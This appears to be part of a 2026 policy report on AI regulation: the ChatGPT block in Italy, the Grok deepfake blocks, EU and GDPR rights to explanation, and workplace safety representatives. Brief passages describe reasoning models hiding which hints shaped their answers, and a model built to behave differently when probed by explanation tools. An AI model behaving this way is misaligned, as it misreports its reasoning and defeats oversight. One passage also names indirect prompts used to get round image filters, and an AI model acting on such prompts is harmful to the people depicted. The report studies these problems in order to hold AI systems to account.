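The timing suggests that the Garante lost much of its leverage when it lifted the block. OpenAI reported on the first seven conditions two days early, but the Garante never approved the media campaign. However, the first seven mostly required web pages and forms, which are easier to produce than a national campaign or a reliable age check. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures, but instead of imposing a new block, it later treated the failed campaign as one of the grounds for a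 fine. A regulator that cares about a difficult safeguard would do better to require it before the service reopens, though users would then have to wait longer.

### What happened to the fine

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after the block. The fine equalled 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023 (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, identify a legal basis for training before starting it, inform people properly, check ages, and carry out the campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. This was the first time it had used its power to impose a campaign as a penalty.

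OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European base in February 2024.

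The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024. It had already sent Ireland the part of the case that it considered ongoing, which included ChatGPT's false statements about people. The court rejected this distinction and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland once the subsidiary gained recognition, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. Other European authorities with open cases had already sent their files there.

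The court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements. Meanwhile the fine is void, and so is the order to run a new campaign to make up for the one OpenAI should have run in May 2023.

OpenAI appealed only the 2024 decision, so the judgment does not affect the original block. National authorities can still take urgent measures against a company based elsewhere in the EU, but the GDPR limits these to three months. That is long enough to repeat what Italy did in the spring of 2023, but a safeguard that has to last for years needs the support of the authority in the company's home country.

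The Garante has continued to use emergency blocks. In January 2025 it ordered one against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It has also blocked Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people (Garante Privacy, 2026). Clothoff shows the limits of setting conditions, because an app designed to make such images without people's consent has little other use.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok had many other uses, so governments could reasonably ask xAI to fix it. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access first. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January 2026 and lifted the block on 21 January. By 26 January all three countries had restored access, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

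Malaysian and Philippine officials publicly described much vaguer terms than Italy's. Malaysia's communications regulator met representatives of X and Grok on 21 January to discuss preventive measures and compliance with Malaysian law. It later lifted its restriction "following confirmation that additional preventive and safety measures have been implemented", and promised firm action against any future breach. The Philippine government referred to X's explanation and "corrective actions". Neither government named a safeguard in its statement, so a woman in Manila who found a new fake image of herself would not know whether X had broken a promise.

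Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the Philippines' cybercrime centre, said that officials had examined xAI's safeguards and were satisfied. But he didn't say what they had tried, how often Grok had refused, or whether they would try again after the next update. His statement is some evidence that Grok had improved by 21 January, but it is little evidence of whether the safeguards worked against users determined to get around them.

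A more convincing test would use a fixed set of requests, including indirect ones such as asking Grok to show a photographed person in transparent clothing. Officials could run the test before lifting the block and after each major update, and publish the share of requests that Grok refused. They would also need to check that Grok still handled harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused to edit any photograph would otherwise get a perfect score.

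In Europe, the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom each opened formal investigations instead of blocking, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The investigations concern AI-generated sexualised images such as Grok's. An investigation leaves the service available to people who use it harmlessly and gives the regulator time to gather evidence that will hold up on appeal. But it leaves the people in the images unprotected while it continues, unless the company acts on its own.

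The Southeast Asian blocks got a response within days, whereas the Italian investigation took 19 months to produce a fine that a court then annulled. But the Grok case doesn't show that blocks work better, because X was under pressure from regulators on two continents at once, and any safeguards it added may have been a response to all of them. A fair comparison would also require knowing how long the safeguards lasted.

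### A ban that depends on safeguards

In July 2026 the EU made safeguards against such images a general legal requirement. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One bans generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other bans generating child sexual abuse material. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently to judge how well regulators enforce them.

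A developer breaks the new rules if it offers a system intended to produce such material. Offering a general-purpose image generator also breaks them if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. The company can therefore keep a general-purpose system on the market as long as its safeguards are good enough. This resembles conditional approval, but no official has to approve the system before launch.

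In the law's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union gives examples of suitable safeguards: training a model to refuse requests for such images, filtering its output, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report images. Whether a measure is "reasonable" depends on the system, including whether the developer has less control over it because it is open source. A measure is "adequate" if it matches the state of the art and can "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

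This standard is easier to meet than a requirement that safeguards always work. A filter that misses an occasional image could pass, and lawyers will probably argue about how many it can miss. But the word "demonstrably" suggests that a developer will need test results and not only a promise. The public statements about Grok did not include test results. The standard also becomes stricter as users discover ways around the filter. If the company ignores them, a system that was legal in December could be illegal by March.

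The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform. It can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system, and require the company to keep relevant data. If the company offers commitments during an investigation, the office can make them legally binding. A company that breaks them can face fines, as well as penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply.

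Binding commitments address a weakness of the Italian case, where OpenAI's failure to run the campaign had no lasting legal consequence. The AI Office must also publish the main content of its decisions, so a person in a fake image can find out what the company promised. The new rules give the company a right to defend itself and to see the office's file, subject to limits on confidential material, but give no comparable right to the person in the image, who might have told the office that the proposed filter was too easy to avoid.

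The same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes some software for managing workers. Most of those requirements will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2028. Public outcry over fake nude images of real people led to a new prohibition within months. Scheduling software that ignores nurses' requests for Sundays off is unlikely to make the news, and the nurses have little hope of an emergency block.

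### How an affected person can start the process

A regulator can act without a complaint, as the Garante did. An affected person also has several formal ways to ask it to act, which differ in what the regulator must do in response.

| Route | Who can complain | What the regulator owes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR complaint | The person whose data is involved, or a non-profit organisation acting for her | An appropriate investigation, and news of its progress or outcome |
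| Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act | Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act | To take the complaint into account in its supervision |
| Super-complaint under the UK's Online Safety Act | An organisation that meets set criteria and represents users or the public | A response under a procedure set by regulations |

Suppose a woman in Portugal discovers that a chatbot has made a realistic nude image of her. Because the image shows an identifiable person, it counts as her personal data, so she can complain to the Portuguese data protection authority under the GDPR. She can take the authority to court if she hears nothing about the progress or outcome of her complaint for three months, or if she wants to challenge its final decision.

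These rights are valuable but don't guarantee a quick result. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the Portuguese authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. Across the European Economic Area, 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Complaints may still be useful, since an authority may get an image removed without fining anyone.

Delay is a bigger worry. If the chatbot's developer has its European base in Dublin, the Irish authority will normally lead the case. One complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data, filed on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, was still in dispute in January 2025, when an EU court ruled that the Irish authority had to investigate further.

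The woman could also complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, and so could a friend or a women's organisation, because the complaint doesn't have to involve the complainant's own data. The AI Office can open an investigation on the basis of such a complaint, but Article 85 doesn't set a deadline for the office to tell the complainant what it has decided. But if the Portuguese authority responsible for the AI Act sends the office a reasoned request to look into a system, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. The woman may therefore do better to persuade the Portuguese authority to make the request.

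In Britain she would need an organisation to bring a super-complaint to Ofcom, which regulates online services. The complaint must concern a feature of a service, or a company's conduct, that risks significant harm to users or the public, or has a comparably serious effect. A complaint about only one service must also be particularly important or concern effects on a particularly large number of people. The procedure is therefore better suited to challenging the design of a chatbot that produces thousands of these images than to getting one image taken down.

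None of these routes lets her choose the remedy, although she may also be able to sue the company. She can ask for a filter that blocks requests to undress anyone in a photograph, but the regulator can decide that a faster way to report the images is enough.

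## Explanations and human review on request

The GDPR also gives people rights they can use directly against a company. Two of these, the rights to an explanation and to human review, match safeguards from the hospital example. A person can ask by email, usually for free, and the company normally has a month to answer. If the answer is poor, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

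### What Articles 15 and 22 provide

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented.

Even then, the company owes her safeguards. Under Article 22(3), she can give her side, contest the decision, and have a person at the company intervene. That paragraph covers only decisions based on a contract or consent, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a law authorising automated decisions must give her at least the same rights. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes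 it. The article therefore works like conditional approval, because automated decisions are illegal by default and the exceptions require safeguards.

Article 15 lets people find out what data a company holds about them. Someone subject to an automated decision of this kind can also ask, under Article 15(1)(h), for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them.

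These rights would do little for a nurse who dislikes her shifts. If a ward manager really checks each schedule and can change it, the decision is not "solely" automated. A single unwanted Saturday probably isn't a significant enough effect either, although losing her job would be. Because the rights cover only solely automated decisions, companies also have a reason to put a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person does anything useful.

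### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers spent years arguing about whether the GDPR let people demand the reasons for a particular decision. Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create rights. The binding list of safeguards, in Article 22(3), doesn't mention explanations.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that legislators deliberately left this right out. The European Parliament had wanted an explanation requirement in Article 22, but the negotiators put it in Recital 71 instead. Wachter and her colleagues did not think Article 15 created the right either. It uses the same phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Articles 13 and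 14, which require companies to tell people how their data is used. Companies often give that notice before they have made any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. If the phrase means the same thing in Article 15, a rejected customer also gets only a general description.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system and explaining one decision were as different as Wachter and colleagues thought. Someone who knows her own data and has a good enough explanation of how the system uses such data can work out why it rejected her.

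In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) focused more on whether the right to an explanation would help people than on whether it existed. They warned that most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, and that the explanations computer scientists could produce might not match what the law required. They put more hope in measures that improve a system before it harms anyone, such as impact assessments and certification.

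Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, concluded that the GDPR does create a right to explanation when read as a whole and alongside the regulators' guidelines. How much a company must reveal depends on what the person is entitled to do next. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination needs to know which factors counted in the decision.

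Radtke's *Right to explanation* adds a practical answer to the argument from identical wording. If Article 15 only entitled people to the general description they should already have received, asking for it would be pointless. Also, by the time they ask, the company has made its decision and is better able to explain it.

### SCHUFA and the problem of divided responsibility

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only gave lenders information and that they made the decisions.

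OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself count as an automated decision.

The CJEU held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. If the CJEU had ruled the other way, OQ, the loan applicant, could not have got an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

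The nurses in the hospital example face a similar problem when they ask the hospital for something that only the developer can provide. For explanations, the SCHUFA ruling partly solves this problem, since a company that calculates a decisive score is responsible for it. But the judges did not say how often a lender must follow the score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it. A bank that lends to a third of low scorers might escape the rule, and a customer would struggle to find out what share of them it lends to.

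### The refused phone contract

The CJEU also addressed explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend the contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. According to the judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed that her credit standing was very good.

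She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order and lost. In October 2019 a federal court found that CK had not received enough information to understand her score. Dun & Bradstreet had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

That judgment was final, but the city of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new since the judgment. CK then sued the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive, and the expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert said Dun & Bradstreet should also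 supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, in a concise and easily understood form, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the test as whether the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. It might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

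Computer scientists call this last kind of explanation a *counterfactual*. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, helped to popularise it in a later paper with Chris Russell. A counterfactual lets a company explain a result without revealing how the model works inside.

### What a proper explanation would say

Nobody outside Dun & Bradstreet knows how it scored CK, so the figures below are invented. Suppose the score adds up points for four factors, and the operator requires at least 500.

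| Factor | Customer's data | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 27 | 110 | 130 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 60 | 120 |
| District | Below-average repayment | 90 | 140 |
| Payment record | No missed payments | 200 | 200 |
| Total | | 460 | 590 |

A letter that complies with the judgment might read as follows:

> The operator refused your contract because it requires a score of 500 and we gave you 460. We used your age, district, time at your current address, and payment record. Your payment record earned the maximum. You lost 60 points because our records show you moved eight months ago, and 50 because people in your district miss more payments than average. If you had lived at the same address for two years, you would have scored 520. In our highest-scoring district, you would have scored 510. The good rating we sent you earlier came from a different calculation, which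 the operator did not use. You can correct your data, send us your comments, or ask a member of our staff to reconsider the score.

If the customer moved four years ago and registered late, she can prove when she moved and ask for a new score. If most of her neighbours belong to an ethnic minority, she can ask a lawyer whether the use of districts is discriminatory. She also learns that paying her bills even more punctually would not help.

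The statement that Dun & Bradstreet gave certain data equal weight would have allowed none of this. The formula would contain more information than the letter, but she would have to do the arithmetic herself, and a real model may have hundreds of factors.

What the customer learns from the letter also depends on what the company chooses to mention. Both counterfactuals are true, but the one about districts is much more embarrassing for the company. Leaving her district off the list of data would break the rule, because she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. But if the company listed her district and gave only the counterfactual about her time at the address, she might never realise that a different postcode would have got her the contract.

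### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

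This replaces the company's judgment with an outsider's, which is a gain for the customer. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, says people still can't obtain the weights directly, but calls disclosure to the authority a first step. A post on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, stresses that companies don't have to disclose the algorithm itself. Three of that post's authors had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case.

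The weighing might not be very hard for the invented score. A competitor could copy the whole scoring system from a table of the points for every age and district, but one customer's points reveal very little of it. An authority could therefore require the letter above and keep the table confidential. It could also check the letter against the table, which the customer can't do.

The procedure takes time, though. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna for judges there to decide what she should receive.

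### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people affected by a deployer's decision a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the full text as *Article 86*. The right applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Critical infrastructure is also on the list, but Article 86 excludes it.

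| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | The company that made the automated decision or the decisive score | The deployer |
| Type of decision | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Further condition | None | The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
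| What to explain | How the company used her data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Radtke thinks this leaves it a fairly small role, since the GDPR now requires a full explanation of most AI decisions. He expects it to matter mainly for information about the AI system's role in a decision, which could, for example, help someone sue under product liability law.

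Article 86 of the AI Act could matter more when a person makes the final decision. If a manager reads an AI system's ranking of job applicants, thinks about it, and rejects one of them, the decision isn't solely automated, so the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. But the manager has still decided on the basis of the system's output, which is all that Article 86 requires. Article 86 would also apply to the ward manager who checks a schedule, provided that the scheduling system is on the high-risk list and the nurse thinks the shifts are damaging her health.

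### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The European Union's postponement of the rules for high-risk systems does not cover Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 keeps that date as the general starting date and defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

Deployers still have two arguments for ignoring Article 86. First, they could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so there is nothing to explain, because the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is among the postponed sections. This isn't very convincing, because Annex III already exists and Article 86 refers to it directly.

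The other argument is much better. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the postponed date "only if" those systems later undergo significant changes in design. Operators, as the Act defines them, include deployers. The exemption covers the whole Act except its outright prohibitions, not just the postponed sections. A bank that has used a credit-scoring system since 2025 could therefore refuse an Article 86 request to explain a decision until someone significantly changes the system's design after 2 December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

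On that reading, almost nobody can rely on Article 86 today, because any system a deployer uses now entered service before December 2027. A customer could argue that the exemption exists to spare companies from rebuilding and recertifying old products, and that sending her a written explanation requires neither. The recital behind the exemption gives her some support, since it deals mainly with selling further units of an existing design, but the article's wording favours the bank. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

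### What people have obtained by asking

The best-known requests came from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. With support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and the data rights group Worker Info Exchange, they sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European businesses. Some asked why Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and others asked how the companies used their data to allocate trips and set pay.

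The drivers won little against Uber at first. In March 2021 the district court accepted that people at Uber had taken part in the deactivations, though it ordered Ola to explain automated deductions from drivers' earnings. In April 2023 the court of appeal largely reversed the result. It found that Uber had not shown that staff review of some deactivations was more than a formality. Those decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber had to explain them. Ola had to provide information about its drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason for telling the drivers so little.

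In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not given two of the drivers what the court of appeal required. The drivers had a union, a specialist organisation and years of litigation behind them, which someone refused a phone contract usually lacks. An explanation also doesn't restore a driver's account, although it may show her how to get it back. The EU has since given platform workers additional rights.

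For ordinary customers, the best evidence comes from insurance. For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues recruited volunteers to ask 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. The answers had various gaps. Some of the differences between the answers may have come from the law itself, because the words for "meaningful information" don't mean quite the same thing in each language. The CJEU later treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both useful and easy to understand.

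The study predates the 2025 ruling, and insurers might do better now. It also covers a product for which many companies already had standard descriptions of their pricing. Repeating the study with lenders and employers would show whether the ruling has changed what people receive.

### Do human reviewers correct errors?

A customer who gets no useful explanation can still ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But people overseeing an algorithm don't reliably catch its mistakes, and an experiment with doctors suggests one reason.

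Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These were specialists who could examine the evidence directly, and their normal work has higher stakes than a decision about a phone contract.

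A study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a more encouraging result. The hotline's staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault caused the software to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on an incorrect score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

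The hotline staff had information besides the score, since they had taken the calls and could look up the family's records. The radiologists also had independent information, because they could see the images, so having it is evidently not enough. But a reviewer without it has hardly any chance of catching an error. If CK had asked the phone company to reconsider, an employee who saw only "not creditworthy" on a screen could have done no more than repeat it. An employee who could look up whether she had paid her previous phone bills might have overruled the score.

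Both studies tested people who handled a stream of cases, whereas Article 22(3) applies after somebody has objected. That should make the reviewer's job easier, because the customer can point to the mistake. But the customer can only do that if she knows what the company got wrong, so the quality of the review depends partly on the explanation she received first. A company could also have the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the score, which would address the problem in the mammography study more directly than telling people to be careful.

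### Do explanations describe the system accurately?

An additive score like the invented one is easy to explain truthfully, because anyone with the points table can see exactly why the customer got 460. Many modern models have no such table, so developers use a second piece of software to estimate which inputs mattered.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a company could abuse this. LIME and SHAP are widely used tools that test a model by feeding it slightly altered versions of a person's data and measuring how the result changes. The altered data often look unlike any real person's, and the researchers built a model that could tell the difference. It discriminated by race for real people but used a harmless factor when it detected altered data. The tools then often reported the harmless factor as the reason for the model's decisions.

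This took deliberate effort, and most companies probably wouldn't go so far. But explanations can be wrong even when nobody cheats. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, notes that the methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who would rather call these explanations approximations and wants people to use models simple enough to understand for high-stakes decisions.

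Language models raise another difficulty because they can write a fluent explanation of any decision. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a bank shouldn't assume that the reason a model gives for rejecting a loan is the real one.

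Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that an authority can test them. If a company tells a customer that she would have got the contract had she lived at her address for two years, the authority can enter two years into the system and check whether it approves her. This requires access to the system, and the test would not reveal which other counterfactuals the company chose not to mention.

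### A sedative, or a first step towards a complaint

Metikoš thinks the Dun & Bradstreet ruling may turn the right to an explanation into a "procedural sedative", which calms people without helping them to contest anything. Companies write the explanations themselves and don't want to reveal their own wrongdoing. He also thinks the ruling excludes the technical information that an independent expert would need to check what a company says. A company can also stall by claiming a trade secret, because overworked authorities and courts have to settle each claim.

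He also draws on research into procedural justice, which finds that people value being heard even when it doesn't affect the outcome. A sympathetic letter about a refused loan might therefore leave a customer more satisfied and less likely to discover that the bank had discriminated against her.

Metikoš may be too pessimistic about technical information. The judges held that a formula alone isn't an explanation, which doesn't mean nobody may ever see it. Radtke reads the judgment as letting national courts allow limited disclosure of an algorithm where someone needs it to check the company's account. But Metikoš is right that the customer can't easily verify a letter like the one above, and CK's own case began with information that didn't fit the decision.

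Consumer organisations share many of his worries but want to strengthen the right by linking it to complaints. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of national consumer groups, proposes that consumers first ask for an explanation under Article 86. If the explanation suggests that the deployer has broken the AI Act, they would then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC wants official guidelines to set out this process and to encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

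This works only if the explanation contains signs of whatever went wrong. BEUC would like it to reveal, for example, that nobody effectively supervised the system or that its data were biased. A deployer is unlikely to volunteer either fact, and may not know about the bias. A customer can't detect bias from her own data alone, because a score lowered by bias against women looks to her like any other low score.

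Several customers could learn more by comparing their letters. If forty people with spotless payment records all lost points for living in the same two districts, a consumer organisation could take that pattern to an authority, which has the power to inspect the system itself. The drivers in Amsterdam made the progress they did partly because a union and a data rights group had brought their requests together.

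BEUC also wants deployers who refuse to explain a decision to give their reasons within a short, fixed time. The CJEU has ruled at length on what an explanation should include, but CK's main problem for five years was that nobody made Dun & Bradstreet send her one.

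## Safety representatives who can require changes or stop work

Employees have an advantage over customers like CK, because workplace safety law often lets one employee act for the others. A *safety representative* is a worker with legal powers to raise health and safety problems on behalf of colleagues. In Sweden and Australia, she can both demand a change, with an inspector settling any dispute, and stop work that is about to hurt somebody.

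Neither country designed these powers for AI. Sweden's Work Environment Act dates from 1977, but it covers anything that makes work dangerous, which can include software.

### Demanding a change in Sweden

Suppose the hospital is in Sweden and its scheduling software keeps leaving one nurse alone at night on a psychiatric ward. Under chapter 6, section 6a of the Act, the nurses' representative can ask the hospital to investigate a problem or to take any measure she thinks a satisfactory working environment requires. The hospital must answer without delay.

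If it refuses or does nothing, she can take the demand to the Swedish Work Environment Authority, Arbetsmiljöverket. The procedure, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Request for action (6:6a)*, has five steps:

1. The representative writes to the employer, describing the problem, the action she demands and the date by which she wants a reply. She must say that she is using her power under the Act, so that the employer can't mistake the demand for a question.
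2. If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she sends the Authority her original demand, the reply, and a list of the items on which the employer has not acted.
3. The Authority usually inspects the workplace.
4. It orders the employer to fix the problem, bans the work, or turns the representative down.
5. Either side can appeal.

The representative can't revise her demand once she has submitted it. The Authority examines only what her request describes, and the employer must already have had a chance to deal with it. Suppose she asks for a record of every night shift to which the software assigns only one nurse, then realises that a record won't protect anyone from a violent patient. To get a second nurse on the ward, she has to write to the hospital again and wait for another answer.

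This is fair to the hospital, which should hear of a demand before an inspector raises it. But it penalises a representative who doesn't know at the start what to ask for, which is more likely with software than with a broken lift. She would often do better to ask for an investigation first and base her demand on what it finds.

The Authority also refuses to rule on business strategy, personnel policy or the meaning of union agreements. A representative who thinks the hospital should never have bought the software can't use section 6a to challenge the purchase. She has to show that the way the software schedules people endangers their health. Disputes about extra overtime go through a separate procedure, which produced only seven cases in 2025.

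### Stopping work in Sweden

Section 7 lets the representative stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health, if the employer doesn't remove the danger at once. She doesn't have to pay for any losses the stop causes. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* adds that the person in danger can be a hired worker, so the representative can protect an agency nurse as well as permanent staff.

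If the hospital agrees that the danger is serious, it fixes the problem, and work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe. She can therefore in effect set conditions for restarting the work, and nobody needs to tell the Authority. If the hospital disagrees, it has to call the Authority, which normally sends an inspector the same day or the next. The Authority then either bans the work or lets it resume immediately.

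While the Authority considers a demand, the nurse keeps working alone and so bears the burden of delay. After a stop, the hospital bears it and needs a quick decision. A stop therefore requires a much greater danger than a demand does.

A stop also applies to the work, not to the software that arranged it. On the psychiatric ward, the representative could stop a nurse from working alone tonight, and a manager would have to find a second nurse because the patients can't go home. But the software might produce the same schedule next week, so the representative also needs the power to demand that the hospital change its rules.

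### How often representatives use each power

The figures below come from Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report for 2025 and Arbetsmiljöverket's *Årsredovisning 2024*, the report for the year before.

| Year | Demands sent to the Authority | Inspections after demands | Stops that employers referred to the Authority | Inspections after stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 661 | 509 | 171 | 110 |
| 2021 | 606 | 367 | 103 | 62 |
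| 2022 | 485 | 322 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 523 | 338 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 424 | 375 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 469 | 387 | 112 | 51 |

The pandemic inflated the 2020 figures, accounting for 221 of the demands and 103 of the stops. Across the six years, the Authority received about five demands for every stop. The law allows a stop only in an emergency, so this ratio doesn't prove that representatives prefer demands. The table also leaves out demands that employers met and stops that they accepted, which may be the cases where the powers worked best.

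Even so, the numbers are low for a country with about five million employees. In the busiest year, the Authority received fewer than two demands per 10,000 employees. If a right to a ruling encouraged representatives to dispute everything, it should have received far more. Employers may receive many trivial demands that never reach the Authority, but answering those takes little more than a letter.

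The tables don't show how many demands ended in an order, a ban or a refusal. The Authority issued 1,420 orders and bans in 2025, but that total covers all of its work, including more than 28,000 inspections. Fewer than half of the stops in 2025 led to an inspection, partly because the Authority often gets the two sides to agree on a solution themselves. It decides some of the other cases from documents and phone calls.

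An average inspection cost the Authority 10,183 kronor in 2025, and it reports that representatives' requests take more work than its planned inspections. If more of these requests concerned AI, the Authority would also need inspectors who understand software.

Safety representatives in health and social care made 170 of the 469 demands in 2025 and ordered 36 of the 112 stops. The most common reasons for stops were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. The figures show that the two powers work for ordinary hazards, but they don't show how well the powers work for AI because they don't separate out cases about software.

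The Authority already treats software as part of the working environment. In a 2024 campaign, its inspectors visited 1,574 workplaces, mainly consultancies and firms in information and communication, and told 710 of them to investigate and assess the risks of their digital systems, including the mental strain on users. Those visits didn't depend on a request from a safety representative, but a representative worried about scheduling software could demand the same assessment from her employer.

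### Improvement notices in Australia

Every Australian state and territory except Victoria has adopted a version of the model Work Health and Safety Act. Under section 90, a trained health and safety representative can issue a *provisional improvement notice* if she reasonably believes that someone is breaking the Act, or has broken it and is likely to do so again. She must consult that person first. In the notice, she must name the provision, explain the breach and set a deadline at least eight days away, and she can also specify measures to take.

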